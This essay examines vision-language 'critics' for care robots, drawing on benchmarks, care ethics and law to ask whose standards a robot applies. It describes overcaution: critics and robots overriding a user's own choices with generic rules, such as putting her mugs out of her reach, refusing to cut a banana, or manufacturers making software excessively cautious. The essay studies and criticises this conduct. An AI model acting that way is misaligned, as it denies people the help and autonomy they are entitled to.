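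In one of Tian and colleagues' own videos, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising its score because the lid was getting closer to the table. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recordings of bad behaviour, which laboratories usually throw away. One of the models agreed with people more often after the researchers gave it videos of real failures as examples.

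Training a critic on failures can help a lot. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on successes and failures that began from the same position, so it had to learn the small differences between them. On simulated kitchen tasks, it judged progress and failure correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3. With unfamiliar objects, it was still correct 91.4% of the time. When the researchers used it to choose between possible next moves for a real robot, the robot succeeded at stacking in 32 of 50 attempts, up from 23.

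It is less clear how well such a critic would work in an unfamiliar home. In FailBench, the five models that other teams built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Sudhakar and colleagues' critic was not among them, and its accuracy figures come from a single simulator.

### Seeing correctly and judging by the wrong standard

A critic can make two kinds of mistake. It can report that the robot dropped a mug when it didn't, or it can correctly detect a mug on a kitchen chair but rate it as untidy when the owner wants it there. Better vision would prevent only the first mistake, because the second comes from the standard the designers gave the critic.

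Giving letters to the three sets of outcomes from the mug example makes the difference precise:

- G: outcomes that fulfil the instruction
- C: outcomes in G that also meet common preferences
- P: outcomes in G that this particular person accepts

The critic is meant to reject any outcome in G that is outside C, while the care recipient objects to any outcome in G that is outside P. The critic's judgment matches hers only when the outcome is in both C and P or in neither.

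If the critic sees perfectly, there are four possibilities for the wheelchair user who keeps her mugs on a chair:

| | She approves | She objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic approves** | In both C and P: a mug on a low table within her reach | In C but not P: a mug in a cabinet she can't reach |
| **Critic objects** | In P but not C: a mug on the kitchen chair | In neither: a mug on the bathroom shelf |

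Suppose the robot puts away 100 things in her home. She and the critic both approve of 70 and both object to 12. The critic alone approves of 10, and she alone approves of the other 8. The critic has made no mistakes about common preferences, but 8 of its 20 objections are wrong by her preferences, so its precision is 60%. It has also caught only 12 of the 22 things she objects to, a recall of 55%. In this invented example, a critic that perceives everything correctly scores slightly lower than GPT-4V did with poor perception. Someone with more ordinary habits might disagree with the critic about 2 things instead of 18, and would find it a great help.

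A formula shows how much better vision can achieve. Let e be the chance that the critic misjudges whether an outcome meets common preferences, and let d be the share of outcomes on which this person differs from common preferences. If the two are independent, then

chance that the critic disagrees with her = e × (1 − d) + d × (1 − e)

In the example, d is 0.18. A critic that misjudges one outcome in five would disagree with her 31% of the time. Cutting its errors to one in twenty would bring this down to 21%, and removing them altogether would bring it down to 18%, which is as low as better vision can get it. The factor (1 − e) is there because a critic that misjudges common preferences will sometimes match hers by accident, for example by accepting the mug on the chair, which a perfect critic would always reject.

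The loop can make this worse. Suppose the robot detects her other mugs on the chair and puts a clean one beside them. The critic flags this as a fault, so the robot puts the mug in the cabinet instead. The critic finds no fault with that, and the loop ends. The mug is now out of her reach, and the robot has logged the change as a fixed fault.

Guan and colleagues found a mild version of this. GPT-4V criticised a robot for letting go of scissors above a table, where they might have fallen, although the person receiving them already had a firm grip. They found only two criticisms that ignored the circumstances in this way. But their test could hardly have revealed disagreements over personal standards, because they had chosen the faults from public robot videos and their own experience, and nobody in the study had to live with the results.

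More recent work still aims at what people in general would prefer. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), a vision-language model, rather than the person the robot will help, compares pairs of robot videos, and the Bradley-Terry model turns its choices into a ranking of the programs that control the robots. *The Robot's Inner Critic* (2026) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model to revise its own social behaviour. Participants watched simulated clips and rated how understandable, appropriate and likeable the behaviour was. Such ratings are useful for a robot that greets strangers, but less useful for one that will greet the same woman every morning, because she may not want a greeting.

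### Tests against individual people

Few tests measure whether a model can predict what one particular person wants. Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma (2026) note in *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* that most tests of vision-language models cover fixed abilities and generally held preferences. They instead give the model a preference along with the task and test whether it can use that preference. Designers could give a critic a person's own criteria in the same way, so that it applies that person's standard rather than a general one.

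For robots, the closest test is *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026). Ten people looked at 1,800 pictured situations and chose which of five possible robot actions they preferred in each, picking 2.24 on average. They had also answered 78 questions about their background, personality, need for autonomy, empathy, experience with robots and trust in them. Eighteen models predicted each person's choices, with and without a profile based on these answers. Each model's score averages how closely its choices overlapped with the person's and how often the two had at least one choice in common.

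Even without a profile, a model's score depended on whose choices it was predicting. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which had the best overall score in this condition, ranged from 58% for one participant to 73% for another. Some of this spread may come from how many options people picked, since someone who picks four of the five is easy to match. The table shows the same model's results when it received profiles of three of the participants.

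| Participant | No profile | Complete profile | Most helpful version of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.1% | 58.5% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| 6 | 69.8% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Across all 18 models, the most helpful version of the profile raised overall scores by 2 to 17 points. This range overstates what a designer could expect, because the researchers tried ten versions for each person and model and reported the best result. A designer wouldn't know in advance which version to use, and the wrong one can lower scores. One model scored 56% for participant 3 without a profile, 51% with the complete profile, and less than 43% with any single part of it.

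Personality seems to be a weak substitute for asking people what they prefer. People with similar trust in robots tended to make similar choices, but people with similar levels of extraversion tended to make different ones. With only ten participants, these patterns could easily change in a larger group. Showing the models 20 of a person's earlier answers also improved their predictions, and a robot could collect such answers over a few weeks without a personality questionnaire.

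The study is weaker evidence about care than its title might suggest. Zhang and colleagues picked the ten participants from a group of twenty because their answers differed the most, so other people may vary less. One picture shows a wheelchair user in a crowd of tourists. With a profile, the models correctly predicted that participant 10 would choose protection, accessible information and help given with consent, instead of a guided tour. But participant 10 was choosing for the wheelchair user in the picture, who might have wanted the tour.

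The researchers also used a language model to remove any action that wasn't "socially reasonable" before the participants saw the options, so every option was supposed to be in C. The test can show whether a model knows that someone prefers mugs by the kettle to mugs in the cabinet, but it leaves out the woman with mugs on her chair. There seems to be no test of critics that includes people like her.

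### Rules that hold for everyone

Some judgments ought to be the same for every person. Designers can write these down as a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that they put in a model's prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces a way to produce these rules automatically. A model takes an ordinary photograph of a home or office and adds a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. It then generates instructions that someone might give a robot there and writes rules against the bad ones. Software merges the rules from thousands of pictures. Finally, a model looks for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and amends that rule.

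The same team released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models agree with people about which instructions are undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that individuals differ about this, but they choose the correct answer by vote, so the benchmark is another measure of common preferences.

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time with no constitution and 87.7% with a long one of 128 rules. A two-line constitution called "Theory of Mind: Most Humans" did about as well after one amendment, at 88.3%. The long constitution made a much bigger difference when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad, with 80.9% agreement compared with 33.6% without it. Part of that gap exists because the model answered a slightly different question in each case, but written rules still seem to help when something has gone wrong with the model itself.

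The rules vary in how well they would suit a robot that gives personal care:

| Rule, in brief | Does it hold for everyone? |
|---|---|
| Don't swing the arm at high speed near a person | Yes |
| Get consent before acting | Yes, though a person may consent in advance to a routine |
| Don't assume what someone wants; ask | Mostly, but constant questions are tiring |
| Move slowly and predictably near people | Predictably, yes; some diners want a faster arm |
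| Keep the workspace safe and organised | Safe, yes; people disagree about what counts as organised |
| Don't touch door handles without adult supervision | No, though some care institutions might want it |

The rules that hold for everyone mostly prevent injury or require the robot to ask. They don't determine where the mugs go. Rules about tidiness or speed are common preferences, though they sound just as general, and a robot that enforced them would overrule some of the people it serves.

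A critic may need personal information to apply even a rule that holds for everyone. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot must not serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A critic watching a robot serve peanuts can't tell whether the robot is breaking this rule without information about the diner's allergies. The same is true for food that a particular diner can't swallow safely.

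Applying a rule also takes common sense. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because another rule protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues count the first response as a mistake but not the second, because some people think it is wrong to use animals for food.

They conclude that no set of rules suits every setting. They suggest using rules with very high agreement everywhere as a shared basis and letting people adapt the rest to their own culture or workplace. This is sensible, but high agreement doesn't make a rule safe to apply to everyone. Most people would probably vote for keeping mugs in a cabinet, for example. A better test would be whether breaking the rule could injure somebody, and the people asked should include those with unusual bodies and homes.

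A later version of the benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), focuses more closely on injury. Many of its scenarios are based on American hospital records, including one in which a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Five people answered questions about each scenario, and the researchers removed those that drew too much disagreement. This filter makes sense for poisoning, where disagreement probably means that the scenario is unclear, but if applied to preferences it would remove cases in which people want different things.

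The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury correctly in 92% of the written scenarios. They were less accurate with video, where GPT-5 scored 40 points lower. When given a robot's physical limits, such as how much weight it could lift, and asked which objects in a picture it could handle, the models broke those limits in 39% to 75% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on a critic alone to prevent injuries.

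*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one of Google DeepMind's newest robot models, which can stop a robot safely if someone comes too close. That suits a robot tidying a room, but a robot washing someone's face has to work within touching distance, so it needs other limits, such as a limit on force.

Parada also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking would help with many personal standards, as long as the model detects when it lacks information about what the person wants. A model that is confident that mugs don't belong on chairs would move the woman's mugs without asking her.

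## When standards conflict, and who decides

A robot that learns to leave a mug on a kitchen chair makes the room less tidy but hurts nobody. Granting other requests could injure the person who makes them. For example, a man who chokes easily may want toast, or a woman who often falls may want to walk to the bathroom alone. Care workers have argued about such requests for decades.

### The dignity of risk

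One side of the argument takes its slogan, "dignity of risk," from Robert Perske, who directed an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha. Perske (1972) reported on a study tour of Denmark and Sweden in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, a title whose language is now outdated, as Garland-Thomson (2022) notes in *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*. Youth clubs in Stockholm took members with intellectual disabilities to parts of the city they had never visited, then expected them to find their own way home. In an Örebro workshop, a foreman taught deaf workers to watch their lathes closely, because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break.

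Perske thought that protectors overlook the harm protection does. In his view, someone shielded from every danger never learns to handle one, and the people around her come to think she couldn't. But he asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to what each person could do, and the foreman did train his workers. The article gives no injury figures, so readers can't tell from it how these experiments turned out.

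Eating is risky for many care recipients because difficulty swallowing can cause choking, or pneumonia if food gets into the lungs. The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists' *Eating and drinking with acknowledged risks* (2021) guides British clinicians on when someone may go on eating despite these risks. A therapist examines the person's swallowing and looks for ways to make it safer, such as better posture, softer food or a slower pace. The team presumes that an adult can make her own decision unless there is a proper reason to doubt it, and she may make one that others think unwise. If she lacks the capacity to decide, the team works out what is in her best interests, partly by finding out what she used to want.

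A feeding robot could use such an agreement directly. Posture and pace would become settings, and she would still choose the food.

In practice, few of these agreements arise because a patient insists on a risky food. *Decisions on eating and drinking in older adults admitted with pneumonia* (Yoshimatsu, Hansjee and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 patients at the London hospital where clinicians first developed the approach. Only 31 of them ate with acknowledged risks, while 128 had a modified diet. Clinicians judged that six of the 31 had the capacity to decide, and the usual reason for eating with acknowledged risks was that the patient didn't have long to live. Twenty-nine of the 31 died within a year, which probably reflects who was offered the choice more than the effect of the food.

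Capacity tests can also be unfair. O'Keeffe, Leslie and colleagues (2023), in *Informed or misinformed consent and use of modified texture diets in dysphagia*, object that many policies require a capacity test whenever someone refuses a recommended diet. If staff overestimate the evidence for the diet, they may mistake a reasonable refusal for confusion. A robot could make the same mistake if it treated disagreement with its critic as evidence that its user lacks the capacity to decide.

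Nursing home staff often favour safety. Behrens, Van Haitsma and colleagues (2020), in *Risky Preferences*, held 12 focus groups with 27 nursing staff and described "pervasive risk avoidance". Behrens, Boltz and colleagues (2021) analysed the same groups again in *Nursing Staff Perceptions of Risk Outcomes in Delivering Preference-Based Person-Centered Care* and listed fear, frustration and guilt among the harms to staff. Staff also saw benefits in engaging with risk, such as closer relationships with residents. All 27 worked in homes that inspectors had cited for 6 to 12 health problems, so they may have been warier than most.

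Some of that fear is about blame. *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, a study in Hunan, China, describes assistants who worried about complaints from families, criticism from managers and financial penalties. They became more cautious when they expected to pay for an accident themselves. A robot's manufacturer faces similar pressure, since people will blame it if someone chokes but rarely if lunch is dull. Unless something offsets that pressure, the manufacturer will probably make its software as cautious as the assistants.

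### What the law requires

Laws in the United States and Australia protect choice in care, but they treat risk differently. The American rules for nursing homes are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) took effect on 1 November 2025.

| | US nursing home rules | Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|
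| Risky preferences | The home must reasonably accommodate preferences unless this endangers the resident or other residents | The person has a right to take personal risks |
| Belongings | The resident may keep and use them if there is space, unless this infringes other residents' rights, health or safety | The person has a right to make decisions about them |
| Saying no | The resident may refuse or stop treatment | The person has a right to decide how, when and by whom services are delivered |
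| Someone speaking for the person | A representative decides only as far as the resident or a court allows | A supporter may pass on the person's wishes but may not decide for her |

An American care home could refuse to give the resident toast by citing her own safety. It would find it harder to justify taking away her furniture that way, because the rule on belongings mentions only harm to other residents. The right to refuse treatment has no safety exception.

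The Australian Government's *The new Statement of Rights* (2025) uses bolder wording, telling older people that they control how they live, "even if there is some personal risk". But the Act that sets out these rights requires providers only to take "reasonable and proportionate steps", and lets them weigh the rights against those of other people, including care workers. Nobody can enforce the rights in court, though a person can complain to a commissioner.

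The Act is stricter about restrictive practices, meaning anything that has the effect of restricting a person's rights or freedom of movement. Providers may use one only as a last resort to prevent harm, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest time necessary, and normally with informed consent. A dressing robot that holds on to someone's arm to finish a sleeve could well meet this definition, even if its designers didn't intend to restrict anyone.

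Both sets of rules apply to care providers. Someone who buys a robot for her own home would mostly depend on its manufacturer's choices.

### Two kinds of helper

Disabled people in the independent living movement, which grew in the United States from the early 1970s, wanted control over the help they received. In their model, a disabled person hires and trains a personal assistant, who does each task the way the disabled person directs. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* treats the right to be in risky situations as a foundation of the related self-determination movement.

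The case for this model is that the employer knows her own body and has to live with the result. Other adults eat toast without justifying it to anyone, so she shouldn't have to justify it because someone else feeds her. A helper's judgment may also come partly from fear of blame. But the model depends on the employer being able to give directions and understand the danger, and many people with dementia can't do both.

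Under a professional model, a nurse or therapist has to listen to the person but also has a duty to use her own judgment. Curyto and Taylor (2024), in *Nursing Home Staff Perspectives on Supporting Person-Centered Care*, favour decisions that residents, families and the clinical team make together. Shared decisions protect a resident who is confused or doesn't know that her swallowing has got worse. But a resident can easily lose an argument against her family and the clinical team.

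The table shows what each model would have a robot do if its user told it to do something its critic dislikes.

| Instruction | Critic's objection | Robot as personal assistant | Robot as professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mugs on the chair | The kitchen looks untidy | Leaves them | Leaves them, since tidiness is her business |
| Feed me toast, though the therapist advised soft food | She could choke | Feeds her toast | Looks for an agreed eating plan and contacts the therapist if there isn't one |
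| Stop washing me | She still has soap on her skin | Stops | Stops, mentions the soap and offers to rinse it off |

The models differ only on the toast. Most of a critic's objections are about convention, which a good professional has no duty to enforce either.

A robot is also a poor substitute for a professional, because it can't examine someone's throat or answer to a licensing board. Its version of professional duty would mostly be to warn her and call someone who can judge the danger. For everyday requests, it makes more sense for the robot to behave like a personal assistant. Some people will want more, like the diner who expected a robot to check on him when his hand shook, and they could ask for that in advance.

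### Several people, one robot

A home robot may take instructions from a whole family. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate written profile for each person. Each profile lists the person's habits and preferences, what they never want, and the objects they own. Before each task, a vision-language model called the planner reads the profiles and writes a list of steps for the robot arm.

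The planner's prompt includes an instruction to store only lasting facts. If someone says "I don't want meat today", the system shouldn't record her as a vegetarian. A new request also overrides the profile for that occasion.

For each step, the planner writes a completion criterion, such as "the carrot is in the bowl". A visual judge compares pictures from before and during the step with this criterion, then decides whether the robot should continue the step, move on to the next one or try to recover from a failure. A shield checks the arm's planned movements and blocks those that would bring it too close to an obstacle. In simulated tests of one robot model, the shield cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%.

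The researchers counted how many of the planner's steps suited both the task and the person.

| Test on a real robot arm | Correct steps |
|---|---|
| Making a sandwich from a remembered preference | 24 of 24 |
| Making a sandwich after the preference changed | 20 of 24 |
| Packing a bag using the person's profile | 16 of 16 |
| Packing a bag without information about habits | 16 of 20 |
| Packing a bag with two people's profiles stored | 16 of 18 |

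Remembering preferences works in simple cases, but the last result covers too few steps to show how often the system would confuse two people. Two errors in 18 steps are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 35%.

In another demonstration, the robot lifted a lid to serve a vegetarian a carrot but found meat. It updated its record of what was in the pan and declined to serve the food.

This design only partly personalizes the critic. The judge never receives the profile, but the planner can turn a preference into a criterion such as "the mug is on the kitchen chair". The judge would then accept the mug there, whereas a general-purpose critic might have the robot move it. However, the criteria describe only visible end states, not how fast the robot approached, how hard it pressed or whether the person wanted it to stop. If the planner applies the wrong person's habits, the judge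 will check only whether the robot carried out that plan. Wang and colleagues could fix part of this by having the planner add criteria about how the robot acts, such as "the arm stays on her right".

Separate profiles also cause a problem in shared rooms. The prompt restricts the planner to facts about whoever is making the request. If a husband asks the robot to tidy the kitchen, the planner is supposed to leave out his wife's profile, so her mugs could end up in a cabinet she can't reach. The active user also stays the same until someone else gives a name, so if a son walks in and starts talking without giving his, the robot could mistake him for his mother.

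It would be better to apply the standards of the person who has to live with the result. The robot would then follow the wife's standards for her mugs and her body, whoever gives the instruction. For things the couple shares, it could keep the current arrangement until they agree on another, and it shouldn't simply follow the most recent instruction.

### One possible order

The ordering below combines these ideas, and no law or robot system described here uses all of it. Each level overrides the ones beneath it.

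1. **Hard limits.** The robot never exceeds them, whoever asks.
2. **What the person wants now.** The robot stops if she refuses and otherwise follows her instruction.
3. **Her recorded standards.** The robot uses these if she hasn't said anything about the task.
4. **General judgment.** The critic supplies a default if there is no record, and its objections can give the robot a reason to ask.

Hard limits come first because they prevent injuries that almost no one would choose, such as a fork pressing into the face. The list of limits has to be short because each one takes a choice away from everyone. If designers added a limit for every risk of choking or falling, the robot would avoid risk in almost everything it did.

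A present refusal should count for more than a present instruction. If a woman agrees to have her arm put in a sleeve but then pulls it back, the robot should stop and ask, because stopping is usually easy to undo. American law similarly gives nursing home residents a firmer right to refuse treatment than to have their preferences accommodated.

The critic comes last because its only information about what this person wants is what someone gives it, so it matters most while the robot has few records.

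### When a question is worth the interruption

If a robot asked about every objection, it would wear its user out. Suppose it has a chance p of guessing correctly what she wants. A wrong guess costs her L points, and a question costs her c points in time and attention. If she answers correctly, the robot should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

CarryOn's results can provide rough values for p. It got 16 of 18 steps right with two profiles stored, and 20 of 24 right after a change of preference. The expected penalties for guessing are shown below, using a 1-point penalty for asking a question and invented penalties for mistakes.

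| Mistake | Cost of the mistake | Guessing with two profiles | Guessing after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the wrong towel | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Leaving out her phone charger | 7 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Serving meat to a vegetarian | 20 | 2.22 | 3.33 |

The robot should guess about the towel, ask about the meat, and ask about the charger only after her preferences have changed. Asking is better than guessing if a mistake would be more than nine times as bad as a question before the change, or more than six times as bad after it.

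A critic's objection can lower the robot's confidence enough that it should ask instead of guessing. Suppose the robot is 89% sure about the towel, and a reliable critic's objection lowers that to 60%. The expected loss from guessing rises from 0.33 to 1.2, so the robot should now ask. A critic that objects to nearly everything shouldn't change the robot's confidence.

Asking is much more useful when the robot can reuse the answer. In the towel example, guessing on any single day has a smaller expected loss than asking one question. But if the robot would repeat the same mistake on 30 days, the expected loss is 10 points, and one question could prevent it. Robots should therefore ask about lasting habits early and store the answers, and guess more often about one-off details.

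People don't always answer correctly, either. If her answers are right 95% of the time, a question removes only part of the risk, and the break-even point with two profiles rises from nine to about 16. A real robot would also need a separate estimate of p for each action instead of a trial average, and a higher c when its user is tired.

### Where the order runs into trouble

A woman with dementia is recorded as liking a shower every morning, but today she pushes the washcloth away. Her refusal outranks the record, so the robot stops, covers her and tries again later. If she refuses for days and her skin begins to break down, this ordering doesn't settle what to do next. The robot should then call a person rather than wash her by force on its own judgment, because deciding whether to override her involves her mental capacity, the law and a search for gentler methods.

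Her instructions can be harder to handle than her refusals. Suppose she was a vegetarian all her life and now asks for ham. Under the ordering, the robot would serve it, because her present wish outranks her record. People who think a person's lifelong convictions should survive her illness would object, but others would give more weight to what she wants now. A robot has no special insight into the question. Under the British guidance on eating, clinicians should look at both past and present wishes, so her family and care workers should probably discuss the question before lunch and record what they decide.

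A stale record causes trouble mainly when the person says nothing. Suppose a man's file lists toast as a food he can eat, but he has had a stroke since it was written. The Royal College tells clinicians who find an old eating plan to establish where and when it was made and whether it still applies, and to speak to whoever agreed it if possible. A robot could similarly lower its confidence in a record as the record ages, or after a hospital stay, until the calculation above shows that it should ask.

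CarryOn can correct an outdated record of where food is by looking under the lid. In one test, it got 9 of 12 steps right after researchers secretly swapped the ingredients. A camera can't check in the same way whether a man still likes his tea sweet. The system also keeps only the latest value of each preference, so it can't compare a new value with an old one.

The highest-ranked standards also have to handle harmful requests. If a man tells the robot to hold his wife's arms so that he can wash her, and she refuses, the robot should follow her refusal because it is her body. But if he asks for every painkiller in the cupboard for himself, his instruction outranks the critic's warning, and only a hard limit would stop the robot. Designers would therefore need to set one, such as never handing over more than a prescribed dose, and have the robot call for help.

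The man who wants toast is different because he can understand the danger and change his mind with every bite, and many people would accept some risk of choking for food they enjoy. The robot could remind him once what the therapist advised and, if he still wants toast, feed him slowly in the agreed posture. Since it can't clear a blocked airway, his eating plan should also say who will be nearby. No formula settles every case like the toast or the pills, but it matters how bad the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person has had a real chance to think about it.

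### What can go wrong when a robot knows someone well

The ordering works better the more a robot knows about its user, but that knowledge also brings risks. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe these risks in *Responsible Personalisation*, drawing on three workshops and existing research. They mostly argue how harm could arise, since few studies have followed people who live with personalised robots for years.

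Dependence may be the hardest risk to notice. Suppose a woman can do up her own buttons if nobody hurries her. A robot that measures success by how quickly she is dressed will learn to do them for her. She may welcome the help every morning, but after a year she may no longer be able to do them herself. Andriella and colleagues point out that the robot's own measures would show this as an improvement. Researchers would have to test what she can still do for herself. The robot could also record "does her own buttons" as a standard and wait while she does them. If the manufacturer later withdraws the robot, she will need that skill, or time to rebuild it.

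A robot's wrong inferences about a person can reinforce themselves. If it infers that a man likes quiet mornings, it may stop talking to him before noon. He then says little, and the robot treats his silence as confirmation. Andriella and colleagues warn that a system can grow more confident in a mistaken view of someone as it collects more evidence that its own behaviour has shaped. With a new user, the robot may fall back on assumptions about age or disability when it has little else to use. Occasionally offering something different would help, as long as the change is minor, such as a new tea, and doesn't affect intimate care such as washing. Users should also be able to read and correct what the robot has recorded about them.

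Users lose privacy as the robot stores more about them. CarryOn includes every household member's profile in the planner's input for each request, and the planner runs on a model accessed through an online service. When one person asks for a sandwich, the system also sends out what it has stored about everyone else's habits. Loading only the profiles a task needs would expose less. If a robot helps people wash, their profiles could include facts they have told only a nurse. Owners need a way to delete these profiles, particularly before the robot goes to another home, where the next user's arm may be stiff for a different reason and require different help.
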